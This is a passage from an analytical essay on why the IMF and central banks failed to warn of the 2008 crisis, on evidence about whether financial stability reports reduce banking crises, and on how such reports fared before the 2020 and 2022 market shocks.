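The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* of spring 2006 is the clearest case. It concluded that banks had made the financial system more resilient by passing on credit risk, but it listed nine reservations, including a lack of data on who held the risk and the concentration of roughly 70% of the positions among about ten dealers. Most of the people who commented on the draft thought its conclusions too optimistic, and the IMF's managers asked the writers to call them tentative. Ten of the 24 directors on the Executive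 Board, who represent the member countries, also found them too optimistic. The conclusions still became accepted wisdom at the IMF.

The writers may have suffered from groupthink, but the many colleagues who questioned their belief in written comments did not. The larger problem was that these comments changed so little. Departments sent them near the end of the drafting, when opinions had hardened and there was time to fix only the worst errors. One senior economist told the evaluators that writers learned "how to get past the naysayers".

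The evaluators also blamed confirmation bias, the habit of noticing only the evidence that fits what one already expects. The IMF expected trouble to come from America's foreign borrowing and repeatedly advised the American government to reduce its budget deficit. In 2006 one of the IMF's own departments showed that the borrowing had closely tracked household finances and had little to do with the government's budget. This finding pointed to mortgage debt, but the IMF hardly changed its advice.

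IMF staff respected the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England, which had confidential data on individual banks and employed many excellent economists, and felt uncomfortable contradicting them. This intellectual capture led the staff to demand more proof for criticism than for praise. The IMF called American banks sound although it lacked the data to tell whether they were in danger, and it encouraged other countries to copy the American and British approach. In 2007 its economists noted that Canada's conservative banks earned much lower returns than American ones. Canada came through the crisis without losing a large bank.

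The United States also refused repeated IMF requests between 2004 and 2007 to carry out a full assessment of its financial sector. The economist Biagio Bossone, who had contributed to the evaluation, argued in his own name on VoxEU that the refusal showed who was really in charge, and that the assessment might have given some warning. That is possible, but access alone would probably not have been enough. Britain agreed to such a review in 2006, and the assessors noted the growth of wholesale funding and subprime lending but still called the British banking system one of the strongest among advanced economies.

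### Departments, careers and powerful members

Separate teams wrote the two global reports, and each protected its own area of responsibility. In spring 2007 the *Global Financial Stability Report* judged the financial system resilient largely because the economy was strong, while the *World Economic Outlook* judged the economy safer partly because financial conditions were so favourable. Each team relied on the other's favourable assessment, and nobody was responsible for asking what would happen if both were wrong.

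A third group was the economists who reported on individual countries. Almost half of those who answered a survey said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. One of their departments complained that a draft of the report was too optimistic about the risks, but did not examine those risks in its own work on the large countries it covered. In August 2008 the IMF issued one report in which its economists found Iceland's banking system resilient and another in which they warned that the country's economy could face severe financial strain. Iceland's banks collapsed that October.

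Staff also feared for their careers. Several senior economists said that strongly contrary views could "ruin one's career", while nobody suffered for a conventional judgement that proved wrong. They expected managers to side with a powerful government in any dispute. Some therefore worded documents to avoid complaints, and drafts became milder as they passed through review.

The evaluators found little direct political pressure in the American case, and staff did not recall the American government forcing any changes. Some American supervisors had even urged the IMF to examine complex securities more closely, but the department that covered the United States did not support the idea. Officials in some other large countries did apply pressure, and one economist described the final meetings as "negotiation sessions on language". Self-censorship seems to have done more harm than pressure, and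 it is harder for a reader to detect because no text is deleted.

The IMF's treatment of poorer countries is the best evidence that lack of skill was not its only problem. In 2001, after a series of crises in emerging economies, it began rating how vulnerable those countries were. Using data from September 2007, the staff rated every emerging economy that later asked the IMF for a loan programme as medium or high vulnerability. As early as 2003, some directors and senior staff had suggested rating rich countries too. The IMF did not do so until 2009, and some senior staff said it would have been uncomfortable to tell those governments that they were on the list.

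When staff did test the method on rich countries, using data available in 2006, they found a high risk of crisis in the United States, Britain and Iceland. They had designed the new version knowing what had happened, which makes the result less impressive. But the IMF had already warned emerging economies about credit booms and foreign borrowing, often with poorer data than it had on the United States.

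### Models without banks

IMF economists thought highly of models that included money and asset markets only in rudimentary form. In such a model, a fall in house prices makes families poorer, so they spend less and growth slows, but it can't bankrupt a lender or frighten other lenders into withdrawing funds. The IMF did worry about high house prices in several countries, and in 2004 it put the typical cost of a housing bust at about 8% of GDP. It had also found that about 40% of house price booms ended in a bust, and that busts had often led to expensive bank rescues. Yet the *Outlook* team looked almost entirely at the effect on spending and growth.

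The IMF's financial experts had a different problem. They often measured household finances in a way that made them look strongest at the top of a boom. Suppose a family owns a $300,000 house with a $200,000 mortgage, so its net worth is $100,000. If the price rises to $400,000 and the family borrows and spends another $80,000, its net worth rises to $120,000. It looks stronger than before, but if the price returns to $300,000, the family has only $20,000 left. In 2004 the IMF wrote that rising asset prices had strengthened households in this sense, and reviewers objected that a fall in house prices could quickly wipe out the gain.

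The IMF's stress tests usually had the same gaps as the Bank of England's. Some officials told the evaluators that the tests had encouraged complacency, because nobody explained these gaps alongside the reassuring results.

In a June 2006 paper, a group of the IMF's financial experts tested how large American and European banks would cope if the dollar fell sharply. The banks survived, but the experts called their information "crude and partial". They had examined only three kinds of loan at American banks and had left out any increase in the cost of funding. They also said that many banks were exposed to American mortgages through the securities they held, and that nobody knew where the risk had ended up. They asked the IMF to seek better information from regulators. The briefing for the IMF's talks with governments emphasised that the banks had survived, and then the paper "disappeared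 into hyperspace", as one staff member put it. The IMF merged its two financial departments soon afterwards, and several of the people involved left.

### The staff's reply

The IMF's staff responded to the evaluation at a Board meeting in January 2011. They accepted that the IMF had failed to call attention to the growing risks and agreed with most of the recommendations, but disputed parts of the explanation. They argued that their reports on the United States and Britain had cited many of the vulnerabilities, but that staff had "incorrectly judged their systemic importance". They called groupthink "as much a description as an explanation", and said they had considered dissenting views and found much more evidence for the mainstream one. They added that most financial experts of every background had made the same mistake, and that the few who had not were mostly economists with doctorates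 from American and British universities, like the IMF's own staff.

The first point is largely right. In 2006 the IMF knew that interest-only loans and other unconventional mortgages made up around 40% of new American home loans, but it thought the consequences would be small because few borrowers had defaulted in the past and securitisation had spread the risk. The staff were also right that hiring more varied people would not by itself have fixed this.

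The staff were too optimistic about the United States, Britain, Ireland and Iceland, and more willing to criticise smaller and poorer members. The evaluators' account of deference fits this pattern better than honest misjudgement does. If the staff had simply weighed difficult evidence badly, they should have overstated the danger to some rich countries' banks and understated it for others.

The evaluators and the staff also disagreed about how much missing data contributed to the failure. The evaluators thought it was not a core reason, because the IMF had ignored figures it already had on credit growth and household debt, and had produced its 2008 estimate without any new access to data. The staff replied that they could not have known whether securitisation was spreading or concentrating risk without figures on banks' hidden exposures, which supervisors had refused to share. Both can be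 true, because the IMF needed those figures to say which banks would fail, but could have stopped saying that the risk had left the banks without them.

The evaluators wanted the IMF to lean towards emphasising risks in the most important countries. The staff's strongest argument against this was that it could encourage officials to recite risks as a formality, which would produce more false alarms and lead governments to stop listening. They were partly right, since each issue of the *Global Financial Stability Report* already listed five or six risks. Adding another would not have helped readers, who needed to know which of the listed risks could bring down a bank and roughly what that would cost.

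### A narrow definition and trust in markets

The economists Charles Goodhart and Jean-Charles Rochet found another cause when they reviewed Sweden's Riksbank for the Swedish parliament in 2011. According to Čihák and colleagues, they thought the Riksbank's analysis of liquidity was particularly weak because its definition of financial stability, at the height of the crisis, did not cover problems of liquidity and confidence. Such a definition determines what staff measure. If stability means that banks can absorb their losses, a bank with plenty of capital is stable even if it must renew a large part of its borrowing next month. The Riksbank's tests fit that definition because they counted a funding problem only as an extra expense. Goodhart and Rochet suggested that parliament broaden the Riksbank's mandate.

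Another review, by the consultancy Hallvarsson and Hallvarsson in 2010, noted that the Riksbank, like the IMF, had issued its warnings alongside a judgment that the financial system was stable. The Riksbank's warnings were about Baltic lending.

Trust in markets extended well beyond any one institution. Kohn's reply to Rajan shows it throughout, and it may help explain why Hindmoor and McConnell found so few people in Britain who had been aware of danger. According to Banerji, some IMF managers reportedly thought that anyone whose model predicted a sudden jump in prices should check the model, since markets did not behave like that.

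This trust led regulators to take calm markets as evidence of safety, as the Bank of England did in 2006 and the IMF did with American banks in 2007. But investors charged little to insure banks' debt because they shared the regulators' beliefs, so the low price was not independent evidence. The IMF also discounted a warning sign in the bond market. In 2006 the interest rate on long-term American government debt fell below the short-term rate, as it often had before recessions. The IMF told the G20 that this time it probably didn't signal one, but a recession began at the end of 2007.

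### What the people who warned did differently

The BIS was the best-known institutional critic. The IMF endorsed America's low interest rates, but the BIS and the ECB questioned them. BIS economists had argued for years that it was dangerous for credit and asset prices to grow quickly together, even when inflation was low, and two of them, Claudio Borio and William White, made that case at Jackson Hole in 2003. They measured the build-up of debt because it is visible during a boom, whereas banks' profits and capital look healthiest at the end of one.

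The BIS's record is mixed, however. It identified the vulnerability but underestimated its effect on the banks. Banerji notes that the BIS, like the IMF, also described financial institutions as fundamentally sound.

The economist Nouriel Roubini told an IMF audience in September 2006 that a housing bust could cause wider banking problems, because banks held the mortgage risk directly or indirectly. An IMF director compared Iceland to a hedge fund because it was borrowing abroad to buy foreign assets. Its banks' assets had grown from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%, yet in 2007 IMF staff called the country's prospects "enviable". Some IMF reviewers brought up the British housing bust that began in the late 1980s and Japan's property bubble.

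None of these people seems to have had figures that the IMF lacked. They asked who would bear the loss if prices fell, and did not treat the banks' current health as a sufficient answer. Most could also disagree in public or in the boardroom, because they did not have to negotiate a text with a dozen departments and the government concerned.

The evaluators picked out critics who turned out to be right. Nobody has counted the analysts who made equally confident predictions in those years about disasters that never came. The IMF's own warning about the dollar was one such prediction, and it was well argued and had plenty of expert support. The methods of the successful critics are worth copying, but their success doesn't show how often those methods would produce false alarms.

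The table ties each bias to the step of an early warning that it damaged most.

| Bias | What happened | Step damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | The IMF watched the dollar and paid little attention to household debt | Spot |
| Narrow definition of stability | The Riksbank's definition left out liquidity and confidence | Spot |
| Groupthink and trust in markets | Economists assumed that securitisation had moved the risk away from banks | Size |
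| Intellectual capture | The IMF accepted the American and British authorities' view that their banks were sound | Size |
| Weak models | A fall in house prices could reduce spending but not bankrupt a lender | Size |
| Self-censorship | IMF staff softened their drafts before a government could complain | Say |
| Reassuring headline message | The IMF placed the risks beneath a cheerful overall judgement | Say |
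| Divided responsibility | Nobody had the job of following up Rajan's speech or the paper of June 2006 | Act |

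## Does publishing risk reports make the financial system safer?

A biased report might still do some good. A bank director who reads that household debt is rising may lend more carefully, even if the report opens optimistically. If that happens often enough, countries whose central banks publish reports should have fewer banking crises than similar countries without such reports. Čihák and colleagues tested this with data on 132 countries from 2000 to 2009, which includes the 2008 crisis.

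### Publishing a report

For each country and year, the study recorded whether the central bank published a financial stability report and whether there was a systemic banking crisis. An episode counted as a crisis if the authorities had taken at least three of five kinds of emergency measure, such as nationalising banks, guaranteeing their debts or lending to them on a large scale.

They then fitted a probit model, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no event. The model multiplies each factor by a weight, called a coefficient, and adds up the results to give each country a risk score for each year. It then converts the score into a probability. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of a crisis, −1 means 15.9%, and −2 means 2.3%. Besides the report, the factors included credit growth, economic growth, the exchange rate, bank lending relative to deposits, and the quality of governance.

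Čihák and colleagues found that richer countries and those with larger banking systems were more likely to publish a report, and that countries tended to start about three years after a crisis. Simply comparing countries with and without reports would therefore have mixed the effect of wealth with the effect of reports. To correct for this, they first modelled the decision to publish and then used the result in their model of crises.

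The coefficient for publishing was −0.137, which means fewer crises, but its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, was 0.282, about twice the size of the estimate. For a country with a 15.9% chance of a crisis without a report, the estimate implies that a report would cut the chance to 12.8%, but the data are compatible with anything from about 5% to 28%. Any benefit was too small or too irregular to find in ten years of data, though the study did not show that reports are useless.

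Publishing also made no clear difference to the credit ratings of banks or governments, or to the risk of bank default implied by share prices. There was weak evidence that publishing went with steadier share prices. The data probably make publishing look slightly better than it is, because Ireland's central bank stopped its report in 2008, so the worst years of the Irish crisis count as years without one.

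### Publishing a good report

Reports vary a great deal, so Čihák and colleagues also graded them. They applied 26 criteria, which Čihák had published in 2006, to reports from 44 countries that had each published them for at least four years. The criteria cover a report's aims, overall assessment, topics, data and methods, and structure. The graders judged each of these on clarity, coverage, and consistency from one edition to the next.

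Each report received a grade from 1 to 4 on each criterion. On the definition of financial stability, for example, a report got a 1 if it gave no definition and a 4 if a first-time reader could understand from the definition what the central bank meant by "stable". The overall score was a weighted average of these grades and ranged from 1.00 to 3.66.

The criteria are sensible, and most would suit a report on AI too, but they measure how well a central bank explains itself, not whether its assessment turned out to be right. Stating aims and definitions properly counts for 21% of the total, while a clear and candid overall assessment counts for 5%. The Riksbank's reports scored rather well for stating its definition of stability, although that definition left out liquidity.

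Countries whose reports scored higher for quality had fewer crises. The coefficient was −1.413 with a standard error of 0.499, and an association at least this strong would appear less than 1% of the time if quality made no difference. Countries with better reports also had steadier share prices and banks that the rating agency Moody's rated as stronger. They did not have safer government debt or a lower risk of bank default as measured from share prices.

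### How large an effect is that?

A hypothetical country with a risk score of −1 has a 15.9% chance of a crisis in a given year. If its central bank improves its report by one point, from 2 to 3, and nothing else changes, the coefficient implies that its risk score falls by 1.413 to −2.413 and its chance of a crisis falls to about 0.8%. Better writing and clearer data would therefore make a crisis about twenty times less likely.

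This effect is too large to come from the reports themselves. In the same model, one extra point of quality offsets almost all the added risk when banks go from lending $1 to lending $2 per dollar of deposits. If the country moved from the lowest score in the sample to the highest, its chance of a crisis would fall from 15.9% to about one in a million. Even at the cautious end of the statistical range, one extra point would halve the risk.

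The most likely explanation is that well-run countries have both good reports and few crises. A central bank with skilled staff, good data and some independence will probably write a better report, and the same country will probably supervise its banks better. Čihák and colleagues controlled for the general quality of government, but they acknowledged that no index existed for the quality of policies to keep the whole financial system safe. They corrected for selection when they studied whether countries published reports, but not when they studied report quality, because they thought countries were less likely to choose how good their reports were. That reasoning seems to miss the problem, since the same competent staff could benefit both a country's report and its banks even if the country never chose to write a good report.

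The scores hardly varied over time, so the study compares countries with good reports to countries with bad ones. It gives little evidence about what happens when a central bank improves its report. It used 194 observations, one for each country and year, but similar reports from one central bank do not each count as independent evidence. Most of the crises also belonged to a single worldwide event. The standard error therefore probably understates the true uncertainty.

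The study could not show which part of a report mattered. When Čihák and colleagues tested clarity, consistency and coverage separately, each was associated with fewer crises. When they put all three into one model, broader coverage appeared to make a crisis more likely. Such results are typical when the same central banks score well on all three measures, and they warned that the combined estimates were unreliable.

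Hindsight may have affected the grades too. The problem is limited because Čihák wrote the criteria before the crisis and most of them are easy to check. But the graded reports run to 2009, and one criterion is that no major risk should be missing, which is much easier to judge after the banks have collapsed.

A crisis can also lower a report's score. Iceland's reports for 2009 and 2010 were largely about the crisis that had just happened, and the checklist gives higher scores to forward-looking reports. Čihák and colleagues got similar results using the previous year's scores, but that doesn't remove the problem if a crisis lasts several years.

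The study supports the claim that a good report is a sign of a competent central bank, but whether the report also makes banks safer remains unknown. In a blog post for the World Bank, Čihák made a stronger claim, that well-written reports can improve financial stability.

### Do investors listen?

Crises are rare and have many causes, so it may be easier to look for a report's effect in the days after it comes out. Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2014), in *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability*, did this for more than 1,000 reports, speeches and interviews from 37 central banks over 14 years. In an earlier version of the study, Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2011) counted 367 reports.

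They used software that counts optimistic and pessimistic words to score the overview of each report, then labelled the top third optimistic and the bottom third pessimistic. They used world share prices and recent trends in the national market to estimate how shares in the country's financial firms would have moved without the report. The report's apparent effect was the difference between this estimate and the actual movement.

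Optimistic reports raised share prices, and the gains could last for months, but pessimistic reports had no such effect. In the 2011 version, share prices rose by more than predicted after up to two thirds of the optimistic reports, compared with about half expected by chance.

This is discouraging for anyone who wants to use reports as warnings, because investors responded to reassurance and apparently not to bad news. They may have already known the bad news. The pessimistic reports came after much more turbulent markets than the others did, so prices probably already reflected some of it. Praise may tell investors more, because a central bank can see confidential figures on the banks.

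Higher share prices also don't necessarily mean a safer financial system. Born and colleagues found that the average report grew steadily more optimistic from 2000 until early 2006, then turned gloomier. They took the turn as a sign that central banks had partly anticipated the crisis. That is a fair interpretation, but optimism peaked only about a year and a half before markets froze, after debt had been building up for years. If reports raised bank shares at that point, they made it easier for banks to expand shortly before the crisis.

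Share prices also tended to be steadier after a report. Speeches and interviews had little effect in ordinary times but moved markets during the 2007–10 crisis, when reports had less effect than before. Born and colleagues think timing may explain part of the difference. Reports come out on fixed dates, while governors can choose when to speak, and they spoke about financial stability much more often when markets were in turmoil.

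Few investors are likely to have read the reports in full. In the slides *Central bank communication and financial stability*, Andersson (2017) counted 3,121 downloads of the full text of the ECB's November 2016 report and 357 of the overview.

### Does the tone darken before a crisis?

In *Sentiment in Central Banks' Financial Stability Reports*, Correa, Garud and colleagues (2017) compiled their own dictionary to measure tone, because general word lists misjudge many words that have different connotations in writing about financial stability. Their index is the number of negative words minus the number of positive words, divided by the total number of words, so a higher score means a more negative tone. A 10,000-word report with 400 negative and 250 positive words would score 1.5%.

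*Financial stability governance and central bank communications* (Correa, Claessens and Londono, 2020) finds that this index moves with credit and asset prices and is a good predictor of banking crises. It can be a good predictor even though most reports before 2008 were reassuring, partly because it picks up changes in tone. A central bank can use more negative words than it did a year earlier and still conclude that the system is resilient, as Hurley did in Ireland in November 2007.

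The tone of central banks' risk reports becomes more negative just before a crisis starts, which is enough for a statistical prediction but may leave a regulator no time to make banks raise capital. Among 24 central banks, the average tone was especially negative around the failure of Lehman Brothers, the second rescue of Greece in 2012 and Britain's vote to leave the European Union in 2016, when it was already obvious that something was wrong. Measuring tone by counting negative words also doesn't identify the hazard or its size.

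Counting words is a crude method, since "losses were small" contains a negative word but is good news. SUERF's *Central bank communication on financial stability* describes a newer approach, in which researchers used ChatGPT to sort the sentences of report summaries by topic. They believe this works better than a dictionary-based method.

### Warnings from people who can act

In 2006, the Bank of England could publish its concerns but could not make banks follow its advice. Londono, Claessens and Correa (2021), in *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications*, examined whether warnings work better when a central bank can do more than publish them. They studied 24 central banks from 2005 to 2019. Some sat on a committee with other authorities responsible for financial stability, and some of those committees could use policy tools such as limits on lending. Some central banks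 supervised banks themselves.

Londono and colleagues measured the tone of reports with the same index and compared it with their main outcome, the credit-to-GDP gap, a year later. The gap is how far a country's private debt, relative to its GDP, is above its long-run trend. A large gap is a common sign of a credit boom.

Across all 24 central banks, a report's tone had no clear relation to the later gap. But when a central bank sat on a committee, a darker report tended to come before a smaller gap. Londono and colleagues also estimated the chance that a boom was about to end. After a darker report, that chance rose for central banks with no committee or supervisory role, and it fell only for those on a committee with policy tools.

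These committees also tended to tighten their rules after the tone of their reports became more negative, which suggests much of the benefit came from action. In the journal version, Londono, Claessens and Correa (2024) found that the effect was clearest for committees with more powers, and that those central banks used their tools more consistently with what they said. In an April 2021 draft, Londono and colleagues reported that tone still mattered after they allowed for policy changes, so the words may have helped too.

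The study has several weaknesses. Its sample had too few banking crises to analyse, so Londono and colleagues instead counted turning points, where the credit gap peaked and then fell for at least a year. This measure counts a boom that fades gently the same as one that ends in bank failures. Hong Kong and Singapore each had nine turning points and Germany had none.

The direction of the effect is also hard to determine. A central bank may write a gloomier report because a bust has begun, and credit then shrinks because banks are in trouble. The gap would narrow even if nobody had read the report. To explain the result, this would have to happen more often in countries with committees. It might, since many countries created their committees after 2008, when their booms had already ended.

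Londono and colleagues found that the pattern could not be explained by the other differences they checked, including how independent and transparent the central bank was and how open the country was to foreign finance. Some other findings changed between drafts. In the April 2021 draft, a supervisory role seemed to make no difference to the credit gap, but in the September draft it did. The advantage of sitting on a committee appears in every version, so it is the most reliable finding.

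### Warnings that change what happens

Unlike a weather forecast, a central bank's warning can change whether the event it predicts happens. A warning that prevents the harm it describes is self-defeating. According to Born and colleagues, the economist Lars Svensson argued in 2003 that stability reports are meant to be self-defeating in this way, because people who are warned early can stop a problem from developing.

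A warning that prevents a crisis can look like a false alarm. In their April 2021 draft, Londono and colleagues pointed out that a very effective central bank and a lucky one look the same in the data, because neither has a crisis. Germany's lack of turning points could be due to either effectiveness or luck. This problem mainly affects studies of whether gloomy reports come before crises. Comparisons of crisis rates between countries correctly count successful warnings in favour of reports.

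A public warning can help cause the harm it describes. Born and colleagues cite the economist Alex Cukierman, who argued in 2009 that a central bank with private information about weak parts of the financial system should sometimes withhold it, because publishing it could start a run.

Suppose a bank has £100 million of assets, made up of £20 million in cash and £80 million in long-term loans. It owes £95 million, so it has £5 million of capital. It must renew £40 million of its debt every month, and it can pay everyone as long as its lenders keep renewing. Then the central bank announces that this bank may run short of funds. Lenders owed £30 million decide not to renew, which is sensible for each of them because those who leave last may not get their money back. The bank pays out its £20 million of cash and must quickly raise another £10 million. If buyers will pay only two thirds of what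 the loans are worth, it must sell £15 million of loans, and the £5 million loss wipes out its capital. The announcement has caused the shortage that the central bank warned of, at a bank that was solvent beforehand.

Something similar happened to Northern Rock, where savers queued to withdraw their money once they heard that it had asked the Bank of England for help. The news made its existing shortage of funds much worse.

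Not every warning carries this risk. The central bank in the example named one institution whose lenders could leave within a month. A general statement that households have borrowed too much gives no particular lender a reason to run, and the authorities can respond to it over several years. Markets' failure to react to pessimistic reports also suggests that fears of panic are exaggerated. But central banks chose which warnings to publish and had good reason to leave out the most frightening ones, so this evidence can't show how markets would react to a blunter report.

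Both effects tempt the people who write reports to reassure their readers. The table shows how each choice is likely to look afterwards.

| Headline message | What happens next | How it looks afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | The authorities act and there is no crisis | The central bank raised a false alarm |
| Alarming | There is a crisis | The central bank may have caused it |
| Reassuring | There is no crisis | The central bank was right |
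| Reassuring | There is a crisis | The central bank was wrong, like almost everyone else |

A central bank can look bad for issuing an alarming message even when it was correct, while a reassuring message looks bad only in a crisis, when many others look bad too. Reassurance also brings a quick reward because share prices rise.

Londono and colleagues listed three reasons why a central bank might publish a rosier view than it holds. It may lack independence or be legally unable to reveal what it knows about particular banks. It may fear that bad news would speed up a crisis. Or it may be confident it can solve the problem with its other tools and see no need to frighten anyone.

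They found some evidence for the last reason. When newspaper coverage of financial stability became gloomier, central banks that sat on committees wrote calmer reports than those that didn't. Their calm may have been justified, since their committees also tightened the rules. But it means that outsiders learn least from the reports where the central bank has the most power to act, and they can't easily tell from the report alone whether the central bank's confidence is well founded or wishful thinking.

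Speeches may show the same habit, though the evidence is weaker. Born and colleagues found that optimistic speeches tended to follow worse periods for bank shares than pessimistic ones did, as if governors were trying to cheer markets up. The difference was not statistically significant, so it could be due to chance.

The best time for a frank warning is early in a boom, when banks can still raise capital easily and lenders have no reason to withdraw their money. Few people will believe it then, because banks look healthy. Once defaults have made the warning convincing, some banks are already fragile and a frank report could start a run. A cautious author can therefore justify a calm headline at either stage.

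## Have financial stability reports warned better since 2008?

Many more central banks publish financial stability reports now than before the crisis. Close to 120 countries and territories had one in 2020, up from fewer than ten in the late 1990s, according to *What Can We Learn from Financial Stability Reports?* (Comelli and Ogawa, 2021). Three shocks since the crisis give some idea of whether the reports have improved: the market turmoil of March 2020, the trouble at British pension funds in September 2022, and the failure of the American lender Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023. Central banks now spot more weaknesses than they did in 2006, including some outside banks, but they still tend to underestimate them and struggle to get them fixed in time.

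### What the reports contain now

Comelli and Ogawa, two IMF economists, compared the financial stability reports of 32 central banks, 12 in advanced economies and 20 in emerging and developing ones. Every central bank gave a view on systemic risk, the danger that trouble in finance will disrupt the whole economy. Stress tests appeared in 84% of the reports, including all those from advanced economies. More than a third of the advanced economies' reports also used growth-at-risk, a method that estimates how badly the economy might do in an unfavourable year, given current financial conditions.

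Some central banks had started to look beyond banks. Canada's central bank tested whether bond funds could cope with a sudden rise in interest rates, and Singapore's tested banks and insurers against cyberattacks. But tests of other institutions were less common and less regular than tests of banks, which matters because two of the three shocks started outside banks.

Comelli and Ogawa recorded what the reports contained but did not check whether the assessments were right. They also counted even a general statement about the system's resilience as a view on systemic risk. Hurley's November 2007 statement that the Irish system's ability to absorb shocks was robust would have counted.

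About two thirds of the reports tracked indicators, and many combined them into a single index. Sweden's Riksbank, for example, merges measures of households, companies, banks, property and the country's external position. An index is easy to follow, but it doesn't change if household debt worsens while the external position improves by the same amount. Comelli and Ogawa therefore advised readers to watch the components too.

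They also found that about 40% of the IMF's reports on advanced economies drew on the stress tests in central banks' reports. This saves work, but if a central bank's test has a gap, the IMF's report will have it too, and agreement between the two is then weaker evidence than it seems.

Reports from smaller countries need more improvement. *Financial Stability Reports in Latin America and the Caribbean* (Lim, Klemm and colleagues, 2017) graded 20 of them with Čihák's checklist, and the average was 2.2 out of 4. Most described the recent past and did not point clearly to emerging risks. Few central banks followed up a risk from one edition to the next, so readers couldn't tell whether it had faded or the staff had stopped writing about it.

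### The IMF's warnings after the crisis

The IMF, which had been reassuring before 2008, became much blunter. According to Levine (2014), in *Aspects of IMF Financial Sector Surveillance During the Crisis*, IMF economists strongly warned from early 2008 that the big banks might be insolvent. By spring 2009 they expected banks to write down $2.7 trillion on assets that originated in the United States, and they urged governments to put public money into weak but viable banks. These estimates helped, but they came after the crisis had begun.

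Levine judged the IMF by how prominently it treated an issue, because its staff had written so much that almost every topic came up in some box or footnote.

The IMF also built a much larger system for finding risks. Robinson (2014), in *The IMF Response to the Global Crisis*, counted nine exercises in five departments. He asked whether the IMF identified risks, quantified them, communicated them and followed them up, which is close to the four steps of an early warning. He thought identification had improved a great deal, and quantification had too, at least for the world economy. Country reports lagged. Only 28% of the 32 that the IMF completed in late 2013 included an alternative scenario, and none of the five on advanced economies did.

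Communication and follow-up were weaker. Officials and the IMF's own staff could not absorb so many reports. Attendees praised the confidential Early Warning Exercise, but attendance was limited. In 2014, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office found that most of the senior policymakers it interviewed did not know the exercise's main messages. According to the IMF's *The Chairman's Summing Up*, the directors were divided over the office's proposal to share those messages more widely, and agreed only that wider sharing must not make the discussions less candid.

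The events of 2013 show how the whole system works. The Federal Reserve had been buying bonds on a huge scale to hold down long-term interest rates, and investors had moved some of their money from American bonds to emerging economies. In February an IMF group that looked for unlikely disasters listed an end to the purchases as one of 19 risks. IMF staff then disagreed about what would happen abroad. Some expected the effects to be good, since the Federal Reserve would stop only if the American economy was growing, and most of the IMF's models predicted the same. Others feared that markets would react violently.

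In April the IMF published both views. The *World Economic Outlook* said that any rise in emerging economies' borrowing costs beyond the general rise in interest rates would probably be limited and temporary. The *Global Financial Stability Report* warned that these economies could be vulnerable. The clearest warning, with specific advice, came privately in the Early Warning Exercise. On 22 May Bernanke told Congress that the purchases might slow, and interest rates in emerging economies rose much more than standard models had predicted.

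Robinson concluded that the IMF had identified the risk, though rather late. The IMF was more open to disagreement than in 2006, when reviewers' objections changed little. But it did not turn the disagreement into one clear message, and an official who read only the *Outlook* would have been reassured.

National officials told the Independent Evaluation Office that the IMF's warnings about this episode and the euro crisis were neither timely nor clear. The office also found that staff did not appear to check whether past risks had materialised, so the IMF could not easily learn which of its nine exercises had worked. In a 2013 survey, fewer than 20% of the IMF's junior and mid-level economists agreed that staff could challenge the traditional way of doing things, compared with 58% of the most senior staff.

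### March 2020: a run on the safest market

In its last report before the pandemic, published in November 2019, the Federal Reserve wrote that the core of the financial sector "appears resilient". It named Brexit, trouble in emerging markets and a marked slowdown in American growth as possible triggers. It also noted that hedge funds' leverage was high compared with the previous five years.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the financial sector*, a chapter of the same report, hedge fund data arrive with a delay of three quarters, so readers in November 2019 saw figures for the end of 2018. The chapter did not mention the trade that was about to cause trouble. BNN Bloomberg (2019) reported that staff had done most of the work on the report before September, when the market in which firms borrow overnight against government bonds seized up, and that the report discussed the disruption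 only briefly.

The Bank of England's report of 16 December drew a broader lesson from September: "Investors should not assume that markets will remain liquid at all times." It also warned about open-ended funds, which let investors withdraw money at short notice while holding assets that take longer to sell. Investors who leave first get a better price, so everybody has a reason to hurry, and the Bank wrote that this could become a systemic risk. But the report's summary opened with the result that banks could survive a severe recession, and it gave no estimate of the damage that runs on funds could do.

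Three months later the pandemic closed much of the world economy. According to the Financial Stability Board's *Holistic Review of the March Market Turmoil* (2020), investors first moved into safe assets, as they usually do. In mid-March they began selling even US government bonds (Treasuries) to get cash. The volume of ten-year Treasuries that traders stood ready to buy or sell fell 93% from its February average.

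One cause was a trade that many hedge funds had made. A Treasury bond usually has a slightly different price from a futures contract, which is an agreement to deliver such a bond later. A fund can buy the bond, sell the futures contract and collect the difference. Because the difference is tiny, the fund borrows nearly all the money. Suppose it puts up $2 million, borrows $98 million and earns 0.1% on the $100 million after paying interest. It makes $100,000, a return of 5% on its own money. If the two prices move apart by 1%, it loses $1 million, half its money, and its lenders ask for more collateral. In March 2020 the prices did move apart, and funds unwound almost $90 billion of these trades. Foreign holders sold far more, nearly $300 billion of Treasuries.

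Central banks ended the panic by buying bonds and lending on an enormous scale. The Financial Stability Board thought it highly likely that the stress would otherwise have become much worse.

Central banks should not be blamed for failing to foresee the pandemic that triggered the run, and they judged the banks correctly. British GDP fell by about a tenth in 2020, about twice the fall in the Bank of England's latest stress test, and the banks kept lending, although governments helped them greatly by supporting companies and households. The central banks' mistake was to focus their headline messages on the part of the system that regulators had repaired after 2008, when the run happened in a part that regulators had not repaired.

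The Bank of England got the attention of people who could act. It was already reviewing open-ended funds with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates them, and it announced their first findings on the day it published its report (Bank of England, 2019). Three days later its governor discussed the funds with the Chancellor, the British finance minister, according to the UK government's *Record of Governor and Chancellor meeting on December 2019 FSR* (2019). The review would have taken years, but the market turmoil of March 2020 came three months after the report.

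American regulators have had much longer to deal with the hedge funds. In November 2025, the Federal Reserve wrote that hedge funds had steadily increased their leverage over the previous few years, including in trades involving Treasuries, according to Nicolaci da Costa's *Fed Flags High Financial Sector Leverage*. Regulators now describe this weakness well, after once barely noticing it, but it has grown.

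### September 2022: the right weakness, the wrong size

When interest rates fall, British pension schemes that promise a fixed income in retirement need more money today to pay the same pensions later. Many protect themselves with liability-driven investment, which means holding long-term British government bonds, called gilts, whose prices rise when rates fall. To protect themselves fully without giving up shares and other investments, they buy some of the gilts with borrowed money.

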